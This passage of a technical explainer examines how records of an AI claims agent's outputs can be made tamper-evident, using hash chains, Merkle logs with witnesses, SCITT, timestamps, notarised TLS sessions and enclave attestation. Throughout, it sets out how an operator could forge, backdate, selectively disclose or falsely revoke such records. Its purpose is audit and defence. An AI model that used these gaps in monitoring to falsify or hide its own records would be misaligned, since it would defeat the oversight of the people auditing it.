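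Halo-record's remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. The software can compare the chain with these stored states and give what the documentation calls a "completeness verdict". The term overstates what the check can show, because a witness can reveal that records it knew about have disappeared, but not that the agent ran four times without a record. The documentation warns that a witness run by the operator won't convince the operator's customers. Help Net Security reports that Kuan plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. He therefore has a commercial reason to stress the problem, though the deletion of record 57 is a problem regardless.

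### Merkle logs and witnesses

The methods behind these products are decades old. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta proposed linking timestamps through hashes, so that even the timestamping service would find it hard to backdate a document. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) protected logs on computers that an attacker might later take over. Their logger replaces its secret key after each entry and destroys the old one, so the attacker can't rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. Crosby and Wallach (2009) used a tree of hashes to give short proofs about very long logs. Certificate Transparency, first specified in 2013, applied such logs to the certificates that identify websites, so a site's owner can discover certificates issued without permission.

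A hash chain is awkward to check when it is long. To confirm that record 57 belongs to a chain of 100, a verifier who knows only the last hash needs that record and the 43 after it, which may concern other customers. A Merkle tree, the structure that Farley uses for salted fields, shortens the proof. With H for the hash function and N1–4 for the hash that covers records 1 to 4, the roots of a log with six records and of the same log with eight are:

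```
root(6) = H( N1–4 ‖ N5–6 )
root(8) = H( N1–4 ‖ H( N5–6 ‖ N7–8 ) )
```

An inclusion proof shows that a given record is in the log. For record 6 in the log of eight, the log supplies the hash of record 5, along with N7–8 and N1–4. The verifier hashes record 6 and joins the result with the hash of record 5 to get N5–6. It joins that with N7–8, then joins N1–4 with the result, and checks that the final hash equals root(8). The proof takes three hashes for eight records, at most seven for a hundred, and about twenty, or 640 bytes, for a million.

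A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier time. Suppose the verifier stored root(6) last week and the log now presents root(8). The log supplies the hashes N1–4, N5–6 and N7–8. The verifier combines the first two and compares the result with root(6), then combines all three and compares the result with root(8). If both match, the first six records are unchanged and in the same order. If record 3 had been removed, the log could not supply three hashes that satisfied both comparisons.

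An insurer that deleted record 57 from a Merkle log could still prove consistency with the root for 56 records, but not with the root for 60. As with the chain, somebody must have stored the later root. This is the job of a witness, which follows the same routine at regular intervals:

1. The log signs its current size and root.
2. The witness asks for a consistency proof from the last state it stored.
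3. If the proof is correct, the witness stores the new state and adds its own signature.
4. Verifiers accept only states signed by witnesses they trust.

Without witnesses, a log's operator could show the regulator a log that contains record 57 and the customer a log that omits it, with valid proofs for both. This is called equivocation, and it is detected when two people compare the roots they received or when both rely on the same witness. Figuera traces the idea of co-signing witnesses to a 2016 proposal by Syta and colleagues, in which a diverse group validates a statement before anyone else accepts it.

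The witness offers no protection between visits. If it stores a state every hour, the insurer has up to an hour to delete a record without contradicting any stored state. Timestamps leave a similar gap. Gomes Marques recommends obtaining them at least every 24 hours, and every hour for companies with short deadlines for reporting incidents.

Under Certificate Transparency, major browsers reject a public website's certificate without evidence of logging, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to its owner. Agent logs lack this advantage, because an unrecorded run of the claims agent is still useful to the insurer, which can read the answer and decide whether to try again.

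### The SCITT standards

The IETF has generalised this approach as SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). In June 2026 it published the architecture, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), and the matching proof format, *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026). Both are on the IETF's standards track, unlike the individual drafts by Farley, Chueayen and Gomes Marques. A companion draft on the programming interface, co-written by Birkholz, was in the publication queue in late August.

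In SCITT, an issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which runs the log. The service verifies the signature, applies its published admission rules, adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. "Receipt" here means the log's signed proof of inclusion, not the recorder's statement about an output. Birkholz and colleagues require the log to be append-only, to present the same sequence to everyone with access, and to keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the admission checks. Receipts must support inclusion proofs, while support for consistency proofs is optional. The insurer could register a hash instead of the output itself, and could register the same statement with several services.

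The SCITT architecture was written for software supply chains, where a typical statement lists the components of a program. Figuera found in May that none of the SCITT working group's own drafts covered the tool calls of AI agents. By August, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) listed three other drafts that apply SCITT to records of what agents do.

SCITT is also designed to let readers find an item's complete history. Each statement names a subject, and a reader collects all statements with that subject. For the disputed claim, the subject could be C-1042. But the insurer chooses the subject, so it could register an unwelcome output under another name, and a search for C-1042 would miss it.

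### One record in the log, or all of them

Suppose the insurer registered all five runs under the correct claim number. The lawyer queries the log for every record on C-1042 and receives one, with a correct inclusion proof. The proof shows that the record is in the log, but not that the log returned every matching record. Figuera gives the example of a log that returns ten records when twenty exist. Each of the ten passes every check, while the other ten stay undisclosed.

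The log's operator may have withheld the records, but there are more ordinary explanations. Searches usually run on a separate index, which may lack an entry that the tree contains. Rekor, Sigstore's public log, does not index every field a record can contain, so searching an unindexed field may need extra software. The lawyer may also have searched the wrong log. Figuera describes three remedies.

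For a **signed exhaustive answer**, the log's operator signs a statement that the records returned are all those that match the query, as of a stated log size. If the lawyer later finds another matching record with a position below that size, the signed statement proves that the answer was false. Until then, the lawyer has to trust the operator, so this remedy works mainly by deterring false answers.

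The lawyer downloads the whole log, recomputes the root, compares it with a root that a witness has signed, and searches the records locally. This prevents the log's operator from filtering the results. Records in Figuera's proposed format are 467 bytes each, so a million of them take up less than half a gigabyte. The lawyer still can't recognise the relevant entries if the claim number appears only inside a salted hash and the insurer keeps the salt secret.

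The recorder sends each record to several independent logs, and the lawyer queries all of them. One dishonest log can't suppress a record unless all the others suppress it too. But if the insurer controls the submissions, it can send an unfavorable record to only one log, or to none.

All three remedies concern records that reached a log, and a run that the insurer never recorded is in none of them.

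### Sequence numbers and declared gaps

A sequence number helps when the lawyer receives only part of a log. If the insurer hands over records 311, 312 and 315, the lawyer knows to ask about 313 and 314. Those records may belong to other customers, so a separate count for each claim would be more informative. The latest number also gives the minimum number of records that should exist.

Sequence numbers assigned by the signer are only as reliable as the signer. The insurer could delete record 57, then renumber and re-sign the 43 records after it. A run that was never recorded gets no number, and a record missing from the end leaves no gap in the sequence. Numbers are more useful if an outside party issues them with the request record, before the answer exists. The insurer could then withhold the answer to request 313 but could not reassign its number. *Agent Action Receipts* lists a draft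 that combines sequence numbers with an independent custodian of the log. Asqav's links have no sequence numbers.

Gomes Marques requires a declaration of any failure the recorder can detect. If the signing service is unavailable from 02:10 to 02:25 and twelve actions go unsigned, the next record must include that count and both times. The recorder may reset the count only after signing that record. Without the declaration, the chain would look intact, because the record from 02:26 would link directly to the one from 02:09.

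A chain can also cause gaps. Each record needs the hash of its predecessor, so parallel runs have to queue, and an attacker who blocks the queue can stop the recording. The draft recommends giving up after a few seconds and recording the blockage, rather than silently dropping the record. These declarations help an auditor understand an honest insurer's failures, but a dishonest insurer could omit them or invent an outage to explain missing records.

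### Three sources of time

Suppose the insurer creates a record for "approve, 2500" in June, after the complaint, and dates it 3 March. Whether the backdating works depends on where the verifier gets the time.

A signer can backdate a record if the date comes only from the signer's own clock. The July version of the draft by Gomes Marques requires a synchronised clock and forbids backdating, but verifiers check only that the date is no more than 300 seconds in the future. They must not reject a record merely because its date is in the past, since every old record has a past date. The ban on backdating therefore relies on the signer to comply.

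A separate timestamp authority can sign a record's hash together with the current time. This signed statement is called a token in RFC 3161, the common standard for the service. A token dated 3 March shows that the record existed by then, and in June the insurer could not obtain a token with that date without the authority's help. The token doesn't show how long the record had already existed. To establish the earliest possible time, the record can include a nonce from the customer, as in AEX, or the latest root of a public log. The signing must then have happened between the creation of that value and the timestamp.

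A log's entry time shows that a record existed by then and fixes its place among the other records. Once a witness has stored the log's state, say on 4 March, inserting a record before that point will make the log fail the consistency check. The log's operator could still set its clock wrong, but the witness's stored states limit how far off an entry's time can be.

A timestamp authority and a public log differ most in the case of the five runs. The authority returns its token to whoever asked and need not publish anything. The insurer could get five answers timestamped on 3 March and then, in June, reveal only the one it prefers, with a valid token. All five would be visible in a public log, at least to a reader who could tell that they belong to the same claim.

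### After somebody steals the key

Suppose a thief copies the recorder's key on 1 June, and the insurer revokes it on 10 June. For each source of time, the table shows which records a verifier would accept after comparing that time with the revocation date.

| Record | Signer's clock | RFC 3161 timestamp | Log's entry time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from 3 March | Accepted | Accepted if timestamped before 10 June | Accepted if logged before 10 June |
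| Forged on 5 June with that date | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Forged on 15 June, dated 3 March | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |

In the last row, the signer's clock is useless because the thief writes the date. Yet the revocation rule in Gomes Marques's draft compares the revocation date with the date inside the record. The timestamp that the draft requires would expose the forgery if an independent authority issued it and the verifier also compared it with the revocation date. Figuera instead ties revocation to the time the record entered the log, because a thief can't backdate that. Schneier and Kelsey's method would also prevent the thief from forging entries for March, because the recorder keeps destroying its old keys.

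None of the three clocks detects the forgery of 5 June, because the key was still valid that day. The insurer could fix this by dating the revocation back to the theft. Gomes Marques requires the revocation notice to state the suspected time of the theft and the latest hash in the chain at that time, so that verifiers can reject anything later.

Backdating a revocation also gives the insurer a way to disown genuine records. If the record from 3 March shows "approve, 4800.00", the insurer could announce in June that somebody had stolen the key on 1 March. Verifiers would then reject the record, whether they went by the signer's date or the log's. The lawyer should ask for evidence of the theft and find out when the insurer first published the revocation notice, which an entry in an outside log would show. If the notice appeared after the complaint and dates the theft two days before the disputed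 decision, the lawyer has good reason to doubt it.

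## When the recorder and the source of the output depend on the same things

An insurer that controls both the recorder's key and the announcement of its theft can disown a genuine record by claiming the key was stolen before the record was signed. A similar overlap can make the record itself false. Every proof rests on trust assumptions, which the proof doesn't establish but which must hold for it to mean what it appears to mean. When the output and its record both depend on the same assumption, called a shared trust assumption, a single failure can falsify both. Their hashes will then match, so the customer's lawyer can't detect the problem by comparing them.

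### What the output and the record can share

| What both depend on | A single failure that falsifies both |
|---|---|
| Operator | The insurer's managers want a record of 2500 and have staff change the text before it reaches the recorder |
| Administrator | One employee with full access to both machines makes the same change without telling anyone |
| Cloud account | A thief with the account's password replaces both the agent's program and the recorder's |
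| Key store | A thief copies the key that authenticates the agent's outputs and the key that signs the records |
| Software library | Both programs use a parser that rounds long numbers, so both end up with the same wrong account number |
| Clock | Somebody sets a shared time server back to March, and an output and a record made in June both get March dates |
| Key registry | Somebody who can edit the list of trusted keys adds false keys for the agent's runtime and for the recorder |
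| Paymaster | The insurer pays one company to run the agent and another to record it, and asks both for a favour |

The library failure can happen without anyone acting maliciously. If the verifier also uses the same parser, all three programs will produce the same account number, even though the model never wrote it.

Liu and Yu list the key registry and the verifier's software among the assumptions of their design. If attackers can enrol themselves in the registry, verifiers can't distinguish them from legitimate organisations, and if the software skips a check, it may accept invalid evidence. If an insurer maintains the registry and gives the lawyer a free checking tool, the lawyer depends on the insurer for both, even if another company holds the recorder's key.

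### Three explanations for one record

Suppose the insurer answers the complaint with a signed record of "approve, 2500", dated 3 March, and claims that the agent proposed 2500 from the start. The lawyer can think of three explanations. The agent may have produced that text. Somebody at the insurer may have invented it on 3 March and submitted it to the recorder. Or somebody may have invented it in June, after the complaint.

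Evidence supports an explanation only if that explanation makes the evidence more likely than its rivals do. In terms of odds:

```
odds after seeing the record = odds before
                               × P(record, if the agent produced the text)
                               ÷ P(record, if the insurer invented it)
```

A recorder that signs whatever it receives will produce a valid record whether the agent wrote the text or the insurer invented it before submission. The probability of a valid record is close to 1 in both cases, so having one doesn't change the odds between the two explanations.

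The record counts against invention in June if someone independent fixed its time. Suppose the lawyer starts with the estimates in the second column below, and an outside timestamp authority dated the record 3 March. The June explanation can then be true only if the authority cheated or lost its key, and the lawyer puts the chance of that at one in a thousand. All these numbers are hypothetical.

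| Explanation | Estimate before | Chance of such a record | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent produced the text | 80% | 1 | 88.9% |
| The insurer invented it on 3 March, before submission | 10% | 1 | 11.1% |
| The insurer invented it in June | 10% | 0.001 | 0.01% |

To get the last column, the lawyer multiplies the two middle columns and divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.9001. The agent's figure rises by almost nine percentage points only because the record nearly rules out invention in June. The odds of the agent against invention in March stay at 8 to 1. If the date had come from the insurer's own clock, the third row would also contain a 1 and the record would not change any of the probabilities.

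A recorder can provide stronger evidence if it observes the output instead of receiving a submission. If the insurer could get an invented text past such a recorder only 2% of the time, the odds that the March text came from the agent rather than being invented would rise from 8:1 to 400:1.

People who run agents sometimes have a motive to invent the agents' output. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for checking agents that run on somebody else's computers, cites a report that developers impersonated their own agents for financial gain. It also cites allegations that others manipulated agents' outputs to advertise digital tokens or authorise salary payments.

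### What an in-house recorder still achieves

An insurer that runs its own recorder can fairly reply that the record still has value, because an outside timestamp prevents it from replacing the text after a complaint. To benefit from a false record, it would have had to invent the text on 3 March, before it knew that this customer would object. That would take unusual foresight for one routine claim, so the lawyer should consider targeted invention less likely. The reply is weaker if the insurer quietly moved its cap in front of the recorder, because the cap would then cut every large claim before signing, without any foresight about a particular customer.

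The recorder also protects the insurer from outsiders. A middleware supplier, or an intruder who can edit the archive but lacks the signing key, can't alter the text without causing a mismatch. The insurer's own engineers can use the records to find a fault in the formatter, since they trust that nobody on their side forged them. For all these purposes, it matters little that one company runs everything.

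Moving the recorder to a separate company removes the shared operator but may leave most other shared dependencies in place. The two companies may rent servers from the same cloud provider, use the same open-source library and look up keys in the same registry. The insurer also pays the recording company. A recording company with thousands of clients would risk its business by forging one record, but a small firm that gets most of its income from one insurer may be more willing to forge one. Two departments of the same insurer, with different administrators and separately stored keys, could even protect better against an intruder than two companies that share a compromised cloud provider, though they would not protect against the insurer's board. Independence is always relative to a particular failure, so a recorder can be independent of the insurer's system administrator and still depend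 on the insurer.

### How much a common cause matters

A small calculation shows why it is not enough to use different vendors for the recorder and the system that supplies the output. Suppose each mistakes a false text for a genuine one on 2% of claims. If these failures are independent, both fail on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of claims, or 0.04%.

Now suppose that a common cause, such as a stolen administrator's password, makes both fail together on 1% of claims. Each party's total failure rate stays at 2%. With q for the rate at which each fails separately on the remaining claims:

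```
each party:  0.01 + 0.99 × q  = 0.02       so q ≈ 0.0101
both fail:   0.01 + 0.99 × q² ≈ 0.0101
```

Both now fail together on about 1.01% of claims. In a hundred thousand claims, that is about 1,010 double failures instead of 40, or some 25 times as many. Each party still fails on 2% of claims, so an auditor who tested them separately would miss the difference.

The model assumes that the common cause always affects both parties, that their other failures are independent, and that failures occur at random across claims. The last assumption is the least realistic, because a dishonest insurer would choose which claims to falsify. The model also treats every double failure as equally harmful. Two unrelated faults would rarely produce the same wrong amount, so the lawyer would usually notice a mismatch, but a common cause tends to produce a false output and a false record that agree. The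 factor of 25 therefore probably understates the danger.

If the common cause is reduced, both parties fail together less often, almost in proportion. If it affected 0.5% of claims instead of 1%, and each party still failed on 2% overall, both would fail on about 0.52%.

### Signing by the service that receives the call

One way to remove the insurer from the recording process is to have somebody else's service sign what it received. Figuera develops this idea in a protocol called Sello. It works in five steps:

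1. The agent calls a service, such as a bank's payment interface, and presents an authorisation token. The token contains a public encryption key belonging to the agent's owner, and the token issuer's signature covers that key.
2. The service checks the token, then carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with a hash of the request, a hash of its reply, the result and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the encrypted receipt with its own private key and sends it to a public log.
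5. Later, the owner hashes the token, searches the log for receipts labelled with that hash, checks each one and decrypts it.

An attacker who takes over the agent or the operator's machines can't forge a receipt without the service's key. The signed token has to contain the owner's key. Otherwise, the agent could give the service a different key, and the owner couldn't read the receipts. The token issuer could still insert the wrong key, so it should not be the party the owner distrusts.

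The cryptography takes little time. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. The tests used a simulated log on the same machine instead of the public one, so these times exclude network delay. A service can avoid that delay by answering the agent before submitting the receipt, but a crash between the two steps would lose the receipt.

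Sello still needs at least one of the services the agent calls to be honest. A bank that colluded with the operator could sign a receipt for a payment that never happened. Figuera argues that a real action often involves several services, so a payment with a receipt only from the bank would look suspicious. That argument fails if the bank is the only service involved. A service can also sign a real event a second time, as if it had happened twice. The owner's software treats copies from the same second as one event, but it can't reliably recognise a copy with a later time.

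All the services also depend on one registry, a file that lists their public keys and is signed by a single organisation. Figuera calls the registry a stopgap. An attacker who controlled it could replace every service's key at once, so receipts from several services would no longer be independent evidence.

Figuera says that no services have adopted Sello and that they have no reason to. Regulation could give them one, or payment systems could agree to settle only calls that have receipts. Figuera also compares Sello with seven other systems and marks all seven "no" for signing by the receiver. But the accompanying survey describes Signet, an open-source project in which the server that runs a tool signs its responses with its own key, so signing by the receiver may be less rare than the comparison suggests.

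Sello would be of limited use to the customer in the disputed claim. It is designed to protect an agent's owner from the agent and its operator, but here the insurer is both owner and operator. Only someone with the insurer's private key could read the receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting them to a regulator, who could then read them without the insurer's cooperation, but the current protocol doesn't include this.

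The bank also can't help her, because it receives the payment instruction after the cap has run. It would sign a receipt for 2500 and never see "approve, 4800.00". The service that received or sent the disputed text has to sign it, and for the agent's decision that is the language model's provider.

### Notarised connections

If the provider won't sign its responses, a third party can help the insurer show what the provider's server sent. The insurer can't do this alone because its connection to the provider uses TLS, in which both ends hold the same secret keys for encrypting and authenticating the data. The insurer could use those keys to forge a response containing "approve, 2500" that looks exactly as if the server had sent it. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) compares a saved TLS session to a screenshot of a bank balance. TLSNotary is an open-source project that adds a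 third party, the notary, to the session while it takes place.

#### Two ways to involve a notary

In TLSNotary's original mode, the insurer connects to the provider directly, and the insurer and the notary jointly compute the client's side of the connection using multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties calculate a result without showing each other their inputs. Neither holds the complete session keys during the exchange, so the insurer can't write a false response in the server's name. The notary never sees the text. At the end, it signs a commitment to the encrypted exchange, and the insurer can later reveal selected parts to the lawyer with a proof that they match the commitment. The lawyer checks the notary's signature and the server's certificate.

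The provider doesn't have to cooperate. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the server handles a standard TLS connection and can't detect the notary's involvement.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative. The notary sits between the insurer and the provider, forwards the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy it can't read. Afterwards, the insurer proves in zero knowledge that it knows the secret from which both sides derived the session keys. The proof also shows that these keys correctly decrypt the last messages of the connection's set-up. The notary then checks that the server's later data carry authentication codes made with the same keys. Together, these steps tie the recorded traffic to one real session without giving the notary the keys.

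Proxy mode also assumes that the network connects the notary to the real server. An attacker who could redirect that connection to a fake server could get a false session notarised. The provider also sees the notary's internet address instead of the insurer's, and it may block data-centre addresses.

#### What the notary can still falsify

In both modes, an outsider has to trust the notary. A notary that colluded with the insurer could help it fabricate the whole session, and nobody could detect this by later calculation. The insurer can use zero-knowledge methods to show that it revealed a faithful excerpt of the notarised session, but not that the session took place.

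Someone who acts as the notary doesn't need this trust, because they know they didn't collude. But the customer's lawyer can't take part in a connection that happened in March. Someone else has to act as notary for every claim, before anyone knows which customers will complain, and the lawyer has to trust them. If the insurer runs the notary, it doesn't help the lawyer, who still has to trust the insurer.

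#### From one connection to the agent's decision

A notarised session, like a provider's signature, covers a single response and not the agent's decision. Grigor and colleagues link the response to the decision with an identity document for the agent. It lists the model, the provider's address, the notary's public key, and hashes of the programs that build each request and extract the answer. A verifier confirms that the exchange is genuine, that the request has the declared form, and that the declared program extracts the claimed decision from the response. The insurer therefore can't notarise an unrelated conversation and present it as the claims agent's work.

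Other parts of the agent may need different proofs. Grigor and colleagues show that a combined proof is secure only against attackers that every part of it can withstand. If a notary witnessed the model's response but only the insurer vouches for the damage report in the request, the insurer could invent the report and get a genuine response to it.

The insurer can also notarise five sessions and reveal only one. Grigor and colleagues list selective disclosure and the reuse of old proofs among the limits of their design, and suggest independent timestamps to guard against reuse. The notary's count of sessions, like the provider's bill, would be a partial check on selective disclosure.

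#### Current costs

TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) measured a one-kilobyte request and a two-kilobyte response on simulated home and mobile networks. In MPC mode, the exchange took 14.5 seconds over cable, 10.4 over 5G and 3.6 over fibre. In proxy mode, it took 1.6 seconds over cable or 5G and 1.0 over fibre. Most of the difference comes from about 30 megabytes of preparatory data that MPC mode uploads before the connection starts. That upload takes 52 seconds at 5 megabits per second but about one second at a gigabit, so an insurer with fast servers would wait much less than a customer at home.

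Grigor and colleagues tested MPC mode with real language models, using well-connected cloud servers. The first notarised message took 15% to 80% longer than a direct call. Agents usually resend the whole conversation with each request, so the delay grows as the conversation gets longer. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a direct call took 2.2 seconds, the first notarised message took 3.3 seconds and the 32nd took 7.3 seconds. The paper reports a typical overhead of less than three times the direct time, but by the 32nd message four of the five models tested exceeded that, and the fastest model took almost eight times as long as a direct call. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters to an insurer that takes days to settle a claim.

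Capacity may be a bigger obstacle. The public notary in those tests accepted 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, roughly two pages of plain text, and a claim file can easily exceed that. The researchers' own notary allowed 64 kilobytes.

The software is also unfinished. TLSNotary has released a first beta, and PSE, the Ethereum Foundation group behind the project, plans a production-ready version for the second half of 2026, according to its roadmap. The roadmap also lists full support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused, so an insurer would depend on the provider continuing to accept the older TLS 1.2.

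Peer, a service for exchanging ordinary money and cryptocurrency, decided that notarised TLS took too long and moved its payment checks to isolated hardware at Amazon. Peer says this cut the time from about thirty seconds to under one second. TLSNotary, which admits that it is not neutral, objects that the privacy of Peer's users now depends on the chip and its manufacturer instead of on cryptography.

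### Signatures from the provider

If the provider signed its own responses, the notary would be unnecessary, and neither the insurer nor anyone it pays to keep records could forge those responses. Ansari examined the documentation of four large providers, and none of them offers this. Even if they did, the lawyer would have to establish who the signer was. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues of "shadow" services, unofficial sellers that claim to give access to well-known models. The audit found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints it examined failed a test of which model was answering.

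A shadow service could sign every response with its own key. In AEX, verifiers fetch public keys from a fixed location on the issuer's site, so all the signatures would pass. An insurer that bought cheap access through a shadow service could present validly signed answers from the wrong model, unless the verifier's policy excluded that issuer.

A provider's signature is independent evidence in the customer's dispute because the provider gains nothing from a cut in her payment. The signature would be weaker evidence in a dispute between the insurer and the provider over a faulty model, because the provider would be both the source of the output and its recorder. It could sign a corrected answer as easily as the insurer could sign "approve, 2500".

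### Several recorders and a threshold

An operator can also use several recorders and require a minimum number of matching records. If two of three records must match, corrupting one recorder isn't enough to get a false record accepted, and losing one recorder doesn't stop the system. The next table assumes that each recorder is corruptible on 2% of claims. The last column includes a common cause that affects all of them on 1% of claims, as in the earlier calculation.

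| Signatures required | False record possible, if independent | False record possible, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| One, from a single recorder | 2% | 2% |
| Two out of three | 0.12% | 1.03% |
| Three out of three | 0.0008% | 1.00% |

Using independent recorders greatly reduces the risk. If one event can affect every signer, even the strictest rule leaves the risk at 1%, because extra signatures don't prevent that event. Replacing a shared cloud account with separate ones would therefore reduce the risk more than adding a fourth recorder to the shared account. A strict rule also leaves more outputs without enough signatures when recorders go offline. If each recorder is offline 2% of the time, independently of the others, 5.9% of outputs will fall short when all three signatures are required, compared with 0.12% when two are required.

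The table covers only corrupt recorders. If one program at the insurer sends a corrupt submission, "approve, 2500", to three honest companies, all three will sign it. The threshold doesn't protect against this because all three signatures depend on the same source.

Notaries avoid that problem because they take part in the connection. For important facts, TLSNotary recommends attestations from several independent notaries, so that anyone faking a proof would have to corrupt enough of them to reach the required number. This works for a bank balance, which the customer can request three times with a different notary each time, but less well for a language model, which may give three different answers. The insurer would need a provider that stores the original answer and lets each notary witness its retrieval. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would also solve this, but according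 to TLSNotary that is not yet practical. Other projects require notaries to deposit money that they forfeit for misconduct, which discourages lying only if somebody can detect it.

### How to judge whether a recorder is independent

An auditor or a lawyer can test a claim of independence without reading any cryptographic code:

1. Write down the false statement that the record should rule out, and who would gain from it.
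2. Trace the text from its source to the recorder. List every program, account, key, clock and registry on which the text or the record depends.
3. Next to each item, write who can change it. Include administrators, suppliers and whoever pays them.
4. Mark every person or organisation that could produce a false text with a valid record without anyone else's help.
5. For each marked party, look for evidence from somebody that party doesn't control, and put the new source through the same steps.
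6. State the conclusion together with the names of those who would have to fail or collude for it to be wrong.

In the claims dispute, the statement to rule out is that the agent proposed 2500 when it really approved 4800.00. The insurer would gain 2300. The lawyer asks for a diagram of the system, the list of people with administrator rights, the contracts with the recording company and the cloud provider, and the place where the recorder's public key was available in March. The answers might describe any of these arrangements:

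| | Insurer's own recorder | Outside company that receives submissions | Notarised connection to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies the text | Insurer | Insurer | Provider |
| Holds the signing key | Insurer | Recording company | Notary |
| Could make a false record alone | Insurer | Insurer or recording company | Notary |
| Could add a record in June that appears to date from March | Insurer | Recording company | Notary |

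An outside timestamp would prevent anyone from backdating a record, but would leave the third row unchanged. With the insurer's own recorder and such a timestamp, the lawyer can conclude that the insurer had committed itself to this text by 3 March. The outside company's record supports the same conclusion and is also harder for an intruder at the insurer to forge. Neither record is evidence that the agent wrote "approve, 2500", because the insurer supplied the text in both cases.

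The notarised connection supports the stronger conclusion that the provider's server sent this response, unless the notary signed a false record, lost its key or, in proxy mode, connected to a fake server. The lawyer then applies the same steps to the notary. If it runs in the insurer's cloud account or belongs to the insurer's parent company, the lawyer puts the insurer's name back in the third row. If a regulator or an industry body runs it on separate machines, the insurer would have to corrupt that body to falsify the response. The lawyer would still have to ask how many other sessions there were for claim C-1042, and whether the damage report in the request was the one the customer sent.

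## What trusted hardware adds, and whether it shows which model ran

An insurer that runs its own recorder can falsify a record by changing the recorder's program or by giving the recorder a false text. Running the recorder in a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, makes a change to the program detectable, because the trusted hardware signs a measurement of the program that a remote verifier can check. Whether the enclave also protects against a false text depends on how much of the system runs inside it.

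### Remote attestation, step by step

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a version of this remote attestation that also covers the program's input and output. Applied to the disputed claim, it works like this:

1. The insurer starts a program in the enclave. The TEE hashes the program as it loads and stores the result, the measurement m.
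2. The program reads the claim file x and produces the output r, "approve, 4800.00".
3. The program computes d = Hash(x, r) and asks the TEE for an attestation document.
4. The TEE puts m and d into the document and signs it with a key that the insurer can't reach. Certificates link this key to the company behind the TEE, such as Intel or AWS.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, works out the measurement of the published program independently and compares it with m. Then the verifier hashes x and r and compares the result with d.

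The hardware computes m itself but signs d without checking it. The verifier can rely on d only because m identifies a program whose published code hashes the real input and output. If the insurer rewrote the program to hash "approve, 2500" instead, d would be false, but m would no longer match the published code.

### Who the verifier has to trust instead

The lawyer no longer has to trust the insurer's staff to leave the program alone, but does have to trust the chip maker, the cloud host and whoever reviewed the code.

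The chip maker must have built hardware that measures programs correctly and keeps its signing key secret. The cloud host's role varies. Jin and colleagues used AWS's Nitro Enclaves, where they trust AWS's own software to measure the code and protect the keys, so AWS both hosts the program and vouches for it. AMD's version encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the host's administrators can't read it (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026), but the host still physically holds the machine. The reviewers matter because a matching measurement shows only that the published program is running, and the attestation is just as valid if that program contains a bug.

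Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, concludes that hardware changes what must be trusted but doesn't remove the need for trust. Sokolov adds that whoever compares the measurements must also be independent. If the insurer compares them and reports only "attested", the lawyer is again relying on the insurer.

Research teams have broken some TEEs with physical attacks, including current Intel and AMD products in 2025. Both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. An insurer that keeps the server in its own building has the access these attacks require. Its attestations are therefore weaker evidence that it hasn't tampered with the server than they would be if the server were in a large cloud company's data centre.

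In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft record format for TEEs, Tsyrulnikov (2026) states that a hardware vulnerability, a firmware bug or a compromised supply chain voids every guarantee that depends on the TEE. The draft has no way to revoke a compromised platform, so it advises verifiers to follow TEE makers' security notices and keep lists of acceptable versions. A flaw discovered years later would also cast doubt on old attestations. An independent timestamp showing that an attestation predates the discovery would help, though someone may have known of the flaw earlier.

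### What runs inside the enclave

An insurer can truthfully say that it uses a TEE in any of these arrangements:

| Inside the enclave | What a valid attestation shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recorder only | The approved recorder signed this text | Whether the agent wrote the text |
| Recorder and agent program | The approved agent program produced this text from the data it received | Which model answered the agent's calls |
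| Recorder, agent program and model | The approved program also ran the model itself | Whether the claim file was genuine and how many other runs there were |

If only the recorder is in the enclave, the insurer can still submit "approve, 2500" to it, and the hardware adds little to an ordinary signature. Moving the agent program inside prevents this, because none of the insurer's software handles the output before the recorder hashes it. The insurer could still start the enclave five times, get a genuine attestation each time, and keep only one answer.

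The last arrangement is possible only for someone who has the model's files. An insurer that uses a closed model, such as GPT or Claude, has to call the provider from inside the enclave.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is a filter that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls. Jin and colleagues wanted to let developers prove, without revealing their own agent, that a response had gone through a particular open-source guardrail. An insurer could use such a system to keep its fraud criteria secret and still show that its privacy filter ran.

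The guardrail runs inside a wrapper program that handles everything entering or leaving the agent. The TEE measures the wrapper as it loads. The developer's agent enters afterwards as secret input, so the measurement doesn't cover it. For each response, the wrapper obtains a new attestation that covers the request and the answer.

Tests of the design used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and GPT-5.1 on a rented AWS server. One simulated attack changed a line of the guardrail's code, another changed a byte of the attestation document, and a third changed the response shown to the user. Verification caught the first change in all 10 trials and the other two in all 100 trials each. Hashes and signatures should catch all such changes, so the trials check the implementation. They did not include attacks on the enclave itself or attempts to bypass the guardrail.

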